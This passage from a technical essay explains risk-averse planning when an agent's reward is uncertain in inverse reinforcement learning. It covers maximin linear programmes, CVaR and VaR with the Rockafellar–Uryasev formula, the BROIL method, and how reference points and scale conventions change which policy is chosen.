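The first constraint keeps t at or below the return under each hypothesis, so maximising t maximises the lowest of the K returns. The second requires the agent's discounted visits to each state to equal those from starting there plus those from arriving there. Any u that satisfies these conditions corresponds to a policy that takes action a in state s with probability u(s, a) divided by the total of u over all actions in s. With 100 states, 4 actions and 2,000 hypotheses, the programme has 401 unknowns, and a standard solver handles it easily.

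Syed and colleagues' algorithm, LPAL (linear programming apprenticeship learning), solves this programme with the features in place of the hypotheses and the demonstrator's return subtracted from the right-hand side of the first constraint. It has essentially the same guarantee as MWAL. On a 48 by 48 grid with 2,304 features, LPAL took 11 seconds to find a policy worth at least 95% of the demonstrator's, while the fastest version of MWAL took 1,128 seconds.

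LPAL did worse when the demonstrator was far from optimal. In a driving test with randomly drawn weights, a demonstrator who cared only about speed had an average return of 8.25, while LPAL reached 8.84 and MWAL 9.83. Syed and colleagues suggest that LPAL fails to pick well among policies when several beat the demonstrator. This can happen because no policy can drive faster than a demonstrator already at top speed, so the speed constraint holds t at zero. Any policy that is equally fast and no worse on the other features then solves the linear programme, including the demonstrator's own. The maximin criterion ranks policies with the same worst case equally, even if one of them is better under every other hypothesis. A second linear programme that maximises the average return among the policies that reach the best t would break such ties.

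### Unknown rewards and unknown transitions

These programmes stay linear because the return is linear in the reward and the occupancies don't depend on it. Unknown transition probabilities are harder to handle because they change the occupancies, which can make the return nonlinear. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step it spends in a state, and after each step stays there with probability p. Its return is 1/(1 − γp). With γ = 0.95, the return is 1 for p = 0 and 20 for p = 1, but only 1.9 for p = 0.5, far below the midpoint of 10.5.

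To keep problems with unknown transitions tractable, researchers usually assume rectangularity, which means that the adversary chooses separately for each state. Grand-Clément shows that this assumption isn't necessary for problems with unknown rewards. This matters in practice because reward hypotheses usually link states. For example, if one red tile is harmful, so are the others. He also shows that the agent can act on the current state alone, at least as long as it doesn't observe its rewards along the way. If rewards and transitions are both unknown and the reward may depend on the next state, even deciding whether a fixed policy's worst-case return falls below a given level is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

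### Using the demonstrations to narrow the set

In Syed and Schapire's game, the demonstrations provide a standard of comparison but rule out no weights. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, use them to narrow the set. Each weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and a weight vector w is admissible if the demonstrator comes within ε of the best possible return under it:

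w · μ_E ≥ w · μ(π) − ε for every policy π.

The agent then maximises its plain return under the worst admissible w.

With one inequality per policy, the list is far too long to write out, so Huang and colleagues check it indirectly. They find an optimal policy for a candidate w. If that policy beats the demonstrator by more than ε under w, they reject w, and comparing the two policies gives an inequality that w violates and every admissible weight vector satisfies. The ellipsoid method, a classical optimisation algorithm, can use such inequalities to find an exact maximin policy in polynomial time, but it tends to be slow. In their faster algorithm, the agent and the adversary play T rounds, each responding to the other's past choices with random noise added. With probability at least 1 − 2ξ, the average of the agent's policies falls short of the maximin value by at most k²(6 + 4√ln(1/ξ))/√T.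 This bound shrinks slowly as T grows, so with five features it takes about 104,000 rounds to guarantee a shortfall of at most 1 with 90% probability.

Their small example shows how the result differs from imitation. The demonstrator takes the top of two routes, which is worth 100 under one reward function and 70 under another. The bottom route is worth 90 under both. With ε = 25, both reward functions are admissible, and the maximin policy takes the bottom route because it guarantees 90. Syed and Schapire's agent stays on the top route because the bottom one would earn 10 less than the demonstrator does under the first reward function. If ε were zero, the demonstrator's policy would be optimal under every admissible reward, so it would already be a maximin policy. Planning for the worst case therefore helps only if the demonstrator may have made mistakes or the agent has to act somewhere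 new.

Huang and colleagues test the second case. The demonstrator crosses a 10 by 10 grid with four kinds of terrain, and the agent must then cross a 50 by 50 grid that has a fifth kind, coloured red. Because the demonstration includes no red terrain, only the lower bound of −1 limits how bad it can be. The agent avoids it completely and otherwise favours the same terrain as the demonstrator, unlike a comparison agent given a random weight for red. They report the share of each terrain along the route but not the return, so the experiment doesn't show how much the detours reduce the return.

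In another experiment, a cart balances a pole on a track with a blue block on the left and a yellow block on the right. One demonstrator has encountered only the blue block and keeps to the right. An agent that learns from this demonstrator alone stays in a narrow range and avoids both blocks. When the agent also learns from a demonstrator that has encountered only the yellow block and moves right despite it, the agent extends its range to the right. Each demonstrator adds inequalities that the reward must satisfy, even if the demonstrator comes from a different environment, and the admissible set contains the rewards that satisfy all of them.

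### Coin flips, worst-case rewards and changes of plan

A maximin policy may have to be random. In an example by Grand-Clément, there is one state and two actions. Under one hypothesis, the first action earns 1 at every step and the second earns nothing. Under the other, the rewards are swapped. An agent that always takes the same action has a worst-case return of 0. If it takes the first action with probability x at each step, its worst-case expected return is min(x, 1 − x)/(1 − γ). This is highest at x = 1/2, where it equals 10 for γ = 0.95. Randomizing helps because the adversary has to choose the reward before the agent's actions are drawn. A risk-neutral agent never needs to randomize, since a mixture of policies can't have a higher average return than the best policy in the mixture.

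How the agent uses the coin also matters, although it doesn't affect the maximin value. If the agent flips once and repeats the same action for ever, the average return is again 10 under both hypotheses, but in any single run the person gets either 20 or nothing. If it flips again at every step, the total has a standard deviation of only about 1.6. MWAL produces a policy of the first kind, which randomises once at the start, while the linear programme produces one that randomises in each state. Syed and colleagues show how to turn the first kind into the second without changing the occupancies, by averaging those of the policies in the mixture.

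In the same example, the order of play matters. If the adversary has to choose one of the two reward functions first, the agent takes the action it rewards and gets a return of 20. If 𝓡 also contains all the weighted averages of the two, the adversary can instead choose the reward function that gives ½ for either action. The agent then gets only 10, which is what it could guarantee by moving first. Grand-Clément proves that the order makes no difference to the agent's return whenever 𝓡 is closed, bounded and convex (convex means that it contains every weighted average of its members). Adding the averages doesn't lower the return the agent can guarantee when it moves first, because a policy's return under an average of two reward functions is the average of its two returns, and so can't be lower than both.

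So the maximin policy is also optimal for some worst-case reward function in this larger set. A weighted average of hypotheses is the mean reward of some distribution over them, so a risk-neutral agent with a suitably pessimistic posterior could also choose the maximin policy. But finding the worst-case reward and planning for it isn't enough to identify that policy. If the worst-case reward is ½ for either action, every policy is optimal for it, including the two that have a worst-case return of 0 under the original hypotheses.

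The best policy can also depend on where the agent starts. In another example by Grand-Clément, the agent acts just once, in state s₀ or s₁, and the rewards depend on an unknown number z between 0 and 1. In s₀, one action earns 1 − z and the other loses 1, so the agent always takes the first. In s₁, action a₁ earns 0 and action a₂ earns 2z − 1. The adversary does best with a high z in s₀ and a low z in s₁, but must choose one value for both. The table assumes the agent is equally likely to start in either state.

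| Plan for s₁ | Worst-case return before the start is known | Worst-case return once in s₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Always a₁ | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between a₁ and a₂ | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Always a₂ | 0 | −1 |

Before the start, the coin flip is best because the agent gains back in s₁ what it loses in s₀ when z is high, and its average return is 0.25 for every z. If the agent reaches s₁ and plans again, s₀ no longer counts, so it switches to a₁. Evaluated from the start, an agent that replans this way can guarantee only 0 instead of 0.25. A penalty on spread had the same fault in the earlier example with the unavoidable object. The agent can avoid the problem by computing a policy once and keeping to it. Letting the adversary pick a new reward at every step would also make the agent consistent, but more pessimistic.

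### Ignoring the probabilities

Brown and colleagues consider worst-case methods too cautious, and warn that a car that plans only for improbable disasters may never merge onto a busy highway. These methods give a hypothesis about the reward the same weight however unlikely it is. Suppose crossing an unknown tile earns +1 with probability 0.999999 and −0.01 otherwise, and going round earns 0. The maximin policy goes round because the worst outcome of crossing is below 0.

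An agent that plans for the worst reward function with positive posterior probability benefits from more demonstrations only if they rule out some reward functions entirely. Under the Boltzmann model they never do, because every action has some probability under every reward function, so the agent would act as if it had seen no demonstrations. The designer therefore has to choose a cut-off. Huang and colleagues use ε as the cut-off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst reward function in a sample from the posterior, so the sample size implicitly determines how cautious the agent is. A reward function with a posterior probability of 0.001 has a 5% chance of appearing among 50 independent draws and an 86% chance of appearing among 2,000.

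The bound on 𝓡 can also make the agent too bold. Suppose the demonstrations show that a white tile is worth −0.4, and no weight can be below −1. Ignoring discounting, the maximin policy crosses one unknown tile to avoid three white ones, since −1 is better than −1.2. If the unknown tile is lava, its true value on this scale might be −100. The guarantee covers only reward functions inside 𝓡, and the designer may have chosen the bound for mathematical convenience.

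### When no probabilities can be trusted

Maximin planning is easiest to defend when the agent has good reason to trust its set of possible rewards but no basis for assigning probabilities within it. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) assume only that the true reward fits the feedback, so they choose whatever has the smallest worst-case loss. Huang and colleagues likewise need no distribution over rewards, which they see as an advantage over Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Doing without a distribution is reasonable when the demonstrations barely change the odds between a bad reward and a terrible one, as at the fork with the red tile, because an agent that averages over the two then relies mainly on its designer's guess about those odds.

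The designer can also compute the worst-case loss before using the result, and collect more feedback if it is too high. Lazzati and Metelli call this loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. In their example, a learner estimates how much a person, Alice, prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left. The true difference in return is 0.39. After six demonstrations and comparisons, the difference could still be anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02, so the learner can't tell which policy Alice prefers. The midpoint, 0.2, is the safest estimate and is wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward function that fits the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

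Later that year, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, preferred averaging rewards for agents that must act in a new environment. They object that worst-case policies can be too conservative, and that restricting rewards to the range from −1 to 1 introduces an unknown bias. The worst case as they define it, the largest shortfall from the best achievable return, is also hard to compute in general. They find that averaging can be biased too. Under a uniform distribution over the same range, some policies are optimal for a larger share of the rewards than others, which favours certain demonstrators in advance. They therefore construct a bounded set of rewards in which each policy is optimal for an equal share, and plan with the mean of those that fit the demonstrations.

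This removes the bias between policies, but it provides no evidence about how bad an unvisited tile is, and planning with a mean still ignores the spread. If a wrong guess could be disastrous and the agent has a safe alternative, the maximin policy is still the better choice, provided the set of rewards is wide enough to include the disaster. The case for it is weaker when the probabilities are rough but still informative, because a maximin agent ignores what it knows about which rewards are unlikely. The agent can instead use conditional value at risk, which averages over the worst few per cent of its posterior.

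## Planning for the bad tail: conditional value at risk

Finance has two standard measures of the bad end of a distribution, and both apply to a policy's returns across the posterior. Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the return that the policy reaches or exceeds with probability α. For a finite list of reward hypotheses this needs a slightly more careful wording:

VaR_α = the largest x for which P( ρ(π, r) ≥ x ) ≥ α.

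Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst 1 − α share of the posterior. At α = 0.95, value at risk (VaR) is the highest return in the worst 5%, and CVaR is the average return across that 5%. Brown and colleagues say α typically ranges from 0.9 to 1 in applications where risk matters.

In the room with the red tile, if red is worth either −1 or −101, an agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.95 takes the long route once the probability of −101 passes 0.14%. This is one twentieth of the risk-neutral threshold of 2.7%, because the agent considers only the worst twentieth of its posterior.

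### Crossing a grey region

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, simulate a robot that steers towards a goal past some grey regions. Grey could stand for grass, which is probably easy to cross but may hide mud or holes. The robot is unsure of b, the bonus for crossing:

| Bonus b | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
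| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

(Their reward formula has a minus sign in front of b, but they also describe crossing as favourable on average, which is true only if b is a bonus.) Treat b as the whole return from one crossing. Its mean is +5, so a risk-neutral robot crosses even if it could go round at no cost. The tail looks very different:

| α | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −40 | −500 |
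| 0.9 | 0 | −270 |
| 0.5 | 40 | −38 |

At α = 0.9, the worst tenth of the distribution consists of −500 and −40 in equal parts, which average −270. At α = 0.5, the worst half also includes all of the 0 hypothesis and two thirds of the 40 hypothesis, so the average is (−25 − 2 + 0 + 8)/0.5 = −38.

VaR at α = 0.95 is −40, and it would stay there if the worst hypothesis gave −5,000 instead of −500. At α = 0.9 it is 0, so a planner that used only this number would treat crossing as free of losses. VaR can also jump. At α = 0.95, it would drop from −40 to −500 if the probability of −500 were 0.051 instead of 0.05. CVaR changes gradually, from −491 when that probability is 0.049 to −500 when it is 0.05 or more.

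However, CVaR needs more information than VaR, because the agent has to know how bad the bad hypotheses are as well as how likely they are. Demonstrations give little evidence about how bad they are, so the agent's estimate of the losses in the tail comes mostly from its prior.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

It is tempting to define CVaR as the average of all returns at or below VaR. For a smooth distribution this is correct, but for a list of hypotheses it can average over too much. In the grey region at α = 0.95, a tenth of the probability lies at or below the VaR of −40, so this definition gives −270 instead of −500. Posteriors in inverse reinforcement learning are usually lists of samples, so Brown and colleagues use a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 and that works for any distribution:

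CVaR_α = max over σ of [ σ − (1/(1 − α)) · Σᵣ P(r) · max(0, σ − ρ(π, r)) ].

Here σ is a trial cut-off between the tail and everything else. The shortfall below the cut-off is max(0, σ − ρ), which is zero for every hypothesis with a return of at least σ. The probability-weighted sum of the shortfalls is the average shortfall over the posterior. Dividing it by 1 − α gives the average over the tail alone, provided that the tail has probability 1 − α. Subtracting that average from σ gives the average return in the tail.

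The maximum over σ picks out the right cut-off. Raising σ by one unit adds 1 to the expression and takes away the probability of returns below σ, divided by 1 − α. This is worth doing until that probability reaches 1 − α, which happens at VaR. Between the returns of two neighbouring hypotheses the expression is a straight line, so Javed and colleagues point out that one only has to try σ at each hypothesis's return. For the grey region, this gives:

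| σ | α = 0.95 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −500 | −500 | −500 | −500 |
| −40 | −500 | −270 | −86 |
| 0 | −540 | −270 | −54 |
| 40 | −740 | −350 | −38 |
| 50 | −850 | −400 | −40 |

The highest number in each column is the CVaR. The ties at α = 0.95 and 0.9 occur because the edge of the tail falls exactly between two hypotheses.

### An adversary with limited powers

CVaR is also the outcome of a game like the maximin one, except that the adversary cannot simply pick the worst reward function. The adversary gives each hypothesis a new weight q(r), and no weight may exceed the hypothesis's probability divided by 1 − α:

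CVaR_α = min over q of Σᵣ q(r) · ρ(π, r), where 0 ≤ q(r) ≤ P(r)/(1 − α) and the weights q(r) add up to one.

This dual form agrees with the formula above. For any cut-off σ and any permitted weights, the reweighted average return is σ minus the reweighted average of σ − ρ. Replacing the negative values of σ − ρ with zero cannot increase the result, and neither can then raising every weight to its cap. This gives the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression for that σ, so the adversary cannot push the average below it. If the adversary fills each hypothesis to its cap, starting with the worst, until the weights add up to one, the average equals the expression at σ = VaR.

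In the grey region at α = 0.95, the cap on the −500 hypothesis is 0.05/0.05 = 1, so the adversary can put all the weight there. At α = 0.9, the caps on −500 and −40 are 0.5 each, which gives −270 again. At α = 0, each cap equals its hypothesis's probability, so the caps sum to one. The adversary then has no choice of weights, and CVaR is the mean. As α approaches 1, the caps grow until the worst hypothesis can take all the weight, and CVaR becomes the worst-case return. With 2,000 equally likely samples, this happens at α = 0.9995. At α = 0.95, the adversary has to spread the weight over the worst 100 samples.

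The dual form also shows that CVaR is a case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule of judging each option by its lowest average over a set of distributions. For CVaR at α = 0.95, the set consists of every distribution that gives no hypothesis more than twenty times its posterior probability, so a reward function with zero posterior probability still gets no weight.

### Why value at risk is hard to optimise

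Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, look for the policy with the highest VaR. This policy comes with an easily understood guarantee that the return will be at least a given amount with, for example, probability 0.95. But they proved that finding it is NP-hard in general. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the problem remains NP-hard for general reward distributions even when the agent knows the transition probabilities.

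Suppose there are 2,000 equally likely hypotheses and α is 0.95. To maximise VaR, the agent has to choose 100 hypotheses to ignore. It can then solve the maximin problem over the other 1,900 with a linear programme. But there are about 10¹⁷¹ ways to choose the 100, and no efficient method is known for finding the best choice in general. Maximising CVaR doesn't require this choice, because CVaR depends only on the 100 hypotheses under which the agent's policy does worst.

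To see what goes wrong in the search, suppose an agent can cross grass or gravel. Under one hypothesis, which has probability 0.04, crossing grass gives a reward of −100. Under another, also with probability 0.04, crossing gravel gives a reward of −100. Otherwise, both give a reward of 0.

| Policy | Mean | VaR at 0.95 | CVaR at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always grass | −4 | 0 | −80 |
| Always gravel | −4 | 0 | −80 |
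| Coin flip | −4 | −50 | −50 |

Under VaR, the coin flip scores lower than both of the policies it mixes. An algorithm that improves a policy in small steps can get stuck on one side of such a dip while a better policy lies on the other. CVaR has no such dips, because a mixture scores at least as well as the corresponding average of its parts' scores. Finance theorists call a risk measure "coherent" if it meets a set of conditions that together rule out these dips, and Brown and colleagues criticize VaR for not being coherent.

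The VaR of an existing policy is easy to measure, since one only has to sort the policy's returns and read off the one at the chosen percentile. In his dissertation, Brown (2020) did this for policies in the Atari game Beam Rider, using a posterior inferred from ranked demonstrations. The best of four partly trained policies had a mean return of 57.6 and a 5th percentile of 31.5. A policy that did nothing looked better by mean return, at 102.5, because the learned rewards tended to be slightly positive at every step and the game ran until it timed out. But its 5th percentile was −1,557, and its actual score was zero.

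In another game, Breakout, the tail was misleading. The policy Brown trained on the most probable reward function scored 401, far more than any other, but its 5th percentile was −370. The best of the partly trained policies had a 5th percentile of 6.2 and scored 41. Choosing by VaR would have lost about nine tenths of the achievable score. Brown's explanation is that no demonstration had scored above 32, so the posterior did not rule out that the player should hit only the lower bricks.

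### BROIL: weighing the average against the tail

An agent that maximises CVaR alone ignores how well its policy does under the other 95% of the posterior. Brown and colleagues therefore combine the two criteria in a method they call BROIL, after the title of their paper. It looks for the policy that maximises

λ · (average return over the posterior) + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α.

With λ = 1 this is the risk-neutral rule, and with λ = 0 only the tail counts. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula makes the problem easy to solve, because it expresses CVaR as a maximum over σ. The agent can then search for the best σ and the best policy at the same time. Write pᵢ for the probability of hypothesis rᵢ and ρᵢ for the policy's return under it, which is a sum of occupancies times rewards. The agent chooses the occupancies u, the cut-off σ and one shortfall zᵢ for each hypothesis to

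maximise λ Σ pᵢρᵢ + (1 − λ) · [ σ − (1/(1 − α)) Σ pᵢzᵢ ], subject to

zᵢ ≥ σ − ρᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every hypothesis i,

and to the same conditions on the occupancies as in the maximin programme. The objective penalises every zᵢ, so the solver makes each one as small as the constraints allow, which is exactly max(0, σ − ρᵢ). Everything is now linear. (The version in standard form in Brown and colleagues' appendix has a plus sign before the shortfalls where there should be a minus.)

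With 100 states, 4 actions and 2,000 hypotheses, the CVaR programme has 2,401 unknowns (400 occupancies, 2,000 shortfalls and one cut-off), compared with 401 for the maximin programme. Brown and colleagues solved a gridworld with 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop. Other convex measures of risk, such as entropic risk, could replace CVaR, but the programme would no longer be linear.

The method requires known transition probabilities. If these are uncertain too, even finding the fixed policy with the highest average return is NP-hard, as *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes. Optimizing CVaR over chance outcomes, with a known reward function, also takes more computation, because the agent's best action depends on how much reward it has collected so far. Researchers commonly add this running total to the state, as *Markov Decision Processes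 with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) describes. Brown and colleagues mention an algorithm of this kind that took two hours on a gridworld of similar size.

Suppose now that the robot can avoid the grey region by a detour that costs 10. The detour has a return of −10 under every hypothesis, so its mean and its CVaR are both −10. At α = 0.95, crossing is better when

5λ − 500(1 − λ) > −10,

that is, when λ exceeds about 0.97. At α = 0.9 the threshold is about 0.945, and at α = 0.5 it is about 0.65. Mixing the two routes would not help here, because the detour's return is certain and the score of a mixture lies on the straight line between the scores of the two routes.

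In the dual form, the combined objective multiplies the probability of a hypothesis in the tail by λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) and the probability of any other hypothesis by λ. At α = 0.95 and λ = 0.97, the −500 hypothesis gets a weight of about 0.078 instead of 0.05. A risk-neutral robot that put the probability of −500 at just over 7.8% would also take the detour. So a weight of 0.03 on the tail changes the decision but amounts to a modest correction of the posterior. At λ = 0.5, the weight of the −500 hypothesis would be 0.525.

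### Replacing machine parts

Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on the factory model mentioned earlier, in which a machine passes through four states as it ages. In each state the factory can replace parts or do nothing, and γ is 0.95. There are no demonstrations, so the agent plans with a prior. The cost of doing nothing follows a gamma distribution with a long tail of high costs, and the cost of replacing parts follows a normal distribution. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from these priors and solved the linear programme at α = 0.99 for a range of λ.

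At λ = 1, the policy never replaces parts. As λ falls, it begins to replace them some of the time, and the long tail of very bad returns shrinks a great deal. At λ = 0, it always replaces them in the oldest state and does so with some probability in the second and third. Brown and colleagues plot average return against CVaR for different values of λ and describe the loss of average return as small compared with the gain in CVaR, but they don't quantify this in their text.

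The policy probably randomises for the same reason that the coin flip between grass and gravel had the best CVaR. Replacement, unlike the detour, has an uncertain cost, and so does neglect. If the two are very expensive under mostly different hypotheses, a policy that does some of each never incurs the full cost of either.

How much randomizing protects anyone depends on the application, because the return under a hypothesis is an average over the agent's coin flips. In the grass and gravel example, an agent that crosses only once has a 4% chance of losing 100 whether it flips a coin or not, so the improvement in CVaR from −80 to −50 makes no difference to that one crossing. A factory with many machines can replace the parts in half of them, so its total loss under each hypothesis really is an average, but a doctor with a single patient can't do this. Grand-Clément adds that random policies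 are hard to justify to practitioners, in medicine for example, because they leave part of the decision to a random number generator.

Ruling out randomised policies may make the problem much harder to solve. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) study a related model in which an adversary can change the rewards in only a limited number of states. When only rewards are uncertain, an efficient algorithm finds the best randomised policy, but they show that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, even if only a single reward at the end of the task can change.

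The experiment is also limited because, at α = 0.99, the tail contains only 20 of the 2,000 sampled reward functions, and these come from the long end of a skewed distribution. A different set of 2,000 could easily include a few much worse reward functions, which would change the best policy for λ near 0. Drawing more samples would remedy this. That takes little computation when the prior has a simple formula, but much more when each sample requires solving a planning problem, as in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

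### Subtracting standard deviations instead

A simpler variant scores a policy by its average return minus k standard deviations across the reward hypotheses. Bajgar and colleagues used k = 2 when their agent went round the unknown tile. If the posterior over feature weights is normal, every policy's return is normal too, so this variant is equivalent to using CVaR. CVaR at α = 0.95 is then the mean minus 2.06 standard deviations, and k = 2 corresponds to α of about 0.94. VaR at α = 0.95 is the mean minus 1.64 standard deviations, so even VaR is easy to optimise in this case.

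With linear features, the score is w̄ · μ − k√(μᵀΣμ), where w̄ is the posterior mean of the weights. Standard methods can maximise this efficiently over the possible feature counts μ, but this again depends on the uncertainty being about rewards. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) prove in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that when the variance comes from chance in the world, maximising the mean under a limit on that variance can be NP-hard.

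The standard deviation is a poor substitute for CVaR when the posterior is lopsided. The bonus for the grey region has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 118. Flipping the distribution around its mean turns −500 into +510 and makes the worst outcome −40. The mean and standard deviation don't change, so the variant gives both regions the same score. CVaR at α = 0.95 is −500 for the original region and −40 for the flipped one.

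The variant can even prefer an option that is never better than the alternative. Suppose crossing a tile is worth 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and going round is always worth 0. Crossing has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so with k = 2 it scores −50 and the agent goes round. CVaR can't produce this error, because raising some returns never lowers the average of the worst ones.

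### Who should set α and λ

Brown and colleagues say the choice of α depends on the consequences of a mistake, as in their contrast between the car and the vacuum cleaner. They describe the chosen value as the user's tolerance for risk. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* similarly treats α as reflecting the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

This answer is sensible when the user bears the losses, as the owner of a vacuum cleaner usually does. But a car might hit people other than its users, and a passenger in a hurry has a reason to choose a high λ even though it puts those people at greater risk. In such cases the manufacturer or a regulator should set an upper limit on λ, and the user could only choose a more cautious value.

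The two parameters also require different kinds of knowledge. Whoever built the reward model should choose α, since the choice depends partly on the quality of the posterior. A level of 0.99 is of little use if the agent has only 200 samples, because two of them would determine the tail. The dual form offers a more principled guide, in which the agent allows for the posterior having underestimated the probability of any hypothesis by a factor of up to 1/(1 − α). Someone who thinks the posterior could be wrong by a factor of ten, but not more, therefore has a reason to choose α = 0.9.

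λ sets the exchange rate between average return and CVaR. The agent gives up one unit of average return whenever this raises CVaR by more than λ/(1 − λ) units. The detour around the grey region lowers the average return by 15 and raises CVaR at α = 0.95 by 490, or about 33 units for each unit lost, so the decision changes at λ = 0.97. This rate is meaningful only for a given α. At λ = 0.96, for example, the robot takes the detour if α is 0.95 but crosses the region if α is 0.9.

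People can choose λ by comparing the policies it produces, even if few could say in the abstract what exchange rate they want. The solution of a linear programme changes only at certain values of λ, so there may be few policies to compare. In one version of their gridworld experiment, Brown and colleagues found just four as λ went from 0 to 1, with the changes at about 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. A designer can compute the whole set and show people each route with its average and CVaR. A user or a safety engineer can then choose, for example, between a short cut over red cells and a longer way round.

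Whoever decides should do so before the agent starts, because CVaR, like the other risk-averse criteria, can make an agent abandon its plan when it replans. In the earlier example with the coin toss and the unavoidable object, an agent with α = 0.9 and λ = 0.98 plans to cross the tile but goes around it if it replans after the toss.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Brown and colleagues accepted CVaR as a natural way to make caution adjustable but doubted that it is the best way. A weakness of CVaR when applied to plain returns supports this doubt. Suppose the robot at the grey region also assigns a probability of 0.05 to a hypothesis under which every route's return is 1,000 lower, whatever the bonus turns out to be. At α = 0.95, this hypothesis now makes up the entire tail. Under it, crossing has an average return of −995 and the detour −1,010, so the robot crosses even at λ = 0. The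 1,000 reduction shouldn't affect the choice, since the robot can't avoid it, but it has pushed the −500 out of the tail. Measuring each return relative to that of a reference policy, such as the demonstrator's, under the same hypothesis removes the reduction from the comparison.

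## What a policy's reward is compared with

If the robot measures each route's return relative to the detour's, the 1,000 that misled it at the grey region cancels. The detour then scores 0 under every hypothesis, and crossing scores b + 10, which has a CVaR of −490 at α = 0.95. At λ = 0 the robot takes the detour, as it did before the extra hypothesis was added.

A risk-neutral robot doesn't need this correction. Adding a constant c(r) to every policy's return under each hypothesis r raises every policy's average by the same amount, Σ P(r) · c(r), so the ranking doesn't change. But the worst case becomes the minimum over r of ρ(π, r) + c(r), so the constants affect which hypothesis is the worst. Similarly, they affect which hypotheses make up the tail in CVaR.

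### Two actions and a choice of zero

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Action A has a reward of 4 under one and −1 under the other, while action B has a reward of 1 under both.

| Payoffs | A | B | Best worst case | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they stand | 4, −1 | 1, 1 | B | A |
| Minus A's payoffs | 0, 0 | −3, 2 | A | A |
| Minus B's payoffs | 3, −2 | 0, 0 | B | A |

Under a given hypothesis, each subtraction takes the same number from both actions, so A's advantage over B is 3 under one hypothesis and −2 under the other in every row. The action with the better worst case still changes with the reference. Whichever action is the reference scores 0 under both hypotheses, so the other action has a better worst case only if it is better under both. The choice of reference therefore determines what the agent does when it is unsure.

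The agent can also compare each action with the best one under the same hypothesis. The shortfall is called regret. A's regret is 0 under the first hypothesis and 2 under the second, while B's is 3 under the first and 0 under the second. An agent that minimises its largest regret picks A, since 2 is less than 3. Adding a constant to every payoff under one hypothesis doesn't affect this choice, because it changes the best payoff and the action's payoff by the same amount.

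Dylan Hadfield-Menell ran into the problem while working on inverse reward design. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he recalls that his first attempt at risk-averse planning failed completely and that he took a long time to find out why. His sampler took a random walk through the possible reward functions. Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change how well it fits the evidence, so the constants drifted, and the reward function with the lowest total was often just the one with the lowest constant. He first suggested that the drift would spoil averages too. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that the constants add the same amount to every action's average, even in a sample of ten, and Hadfield-Menell conceded that Filan might be right.

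The remedy was to pick a point on which all the reward functions must agree. Inference cannot supply that point. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that if an agent is supposed to do something different when it doesn't know what to do, "you have to say what to do in that case".

Arbitrary constants can enter a reward model in several ways. Potential shaping changes every return by −Φ(s₀), so two reward functions that lead to identical behaviour can give returns that differ by any constant. A reward that is a weighted sum of features leaves less room for shaping, but its constant depends on where each feature's zero is set. If a programmer adds a fixed vector φ₀ to the feature counts of every run, each return under weights w changes by w · φ₀, which is a different constant for each hypothesis. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a shift in the training environment leaves their posterior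 unchanged. An agent could therefore keep the same beliefs about the weights after the shift but choose a different plan when it optimizes for the worst case.

### Scale

Subtracting a reference does not correct for differences in scale between hypotheses. Multiplying one hypothesis's rewards by 10 can change what a risk-neutral agent chooses, as it did with the −8 tile, and it can also change the choice of an agent that minimizes its largest regret. If the payoffs under the second hypothesis are 10 times as large, A's largest regret is 20 and B's is still 3, so the agent picks B.

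The usual solution is to give all weight vectors the same size, but there are several ways to measure size. Suppose one route has 1 unit less of feature X than another and 2.7 units more of feature Y. Under one hypothesis only X matters, and under an equally likely alternative both features matter equally.

| Convention | Weights if only X matters | Weights if both matter | Average advantage of the first route |
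|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors have length one | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | +0.10 |
| Weights add up to one | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.075 |

Whether the first route is chosen depends on the convention, although each hypothesis ranks all behaviour the same way under both. Measuring a distance feature in feet instead of metres could also reverse the choice. Choosing length one, as Brown and colleagues do, and fixing β amounts to assuming that the demonstrator's preferences are equally strong overall whichever hypothesis is true. Nothing in the demonstrations supports that assumption. A designer with no better source for the scale can at least check whether the plan changes under a different convention.

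### A written reward as evidence

In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the designer's hand-written reward function the proxy. They assume the designer chose it because it makes the robot behave well in the training environment. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell describes a company that fills a warehouse with mock living rooms and has its engineers adjust the reward until the robot tidies them properly. The engineers have tested the reward only on things in the warehouse.

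Let w̃ be the weights of the proxy and φ̃ the feature counts that a robot following it would produce in the training environment. If the true weights are w, the probability that the designer writes this proxy is

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy the designer could have written, and β is the designer's skill. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over the true weights, as it does with demonstrations.

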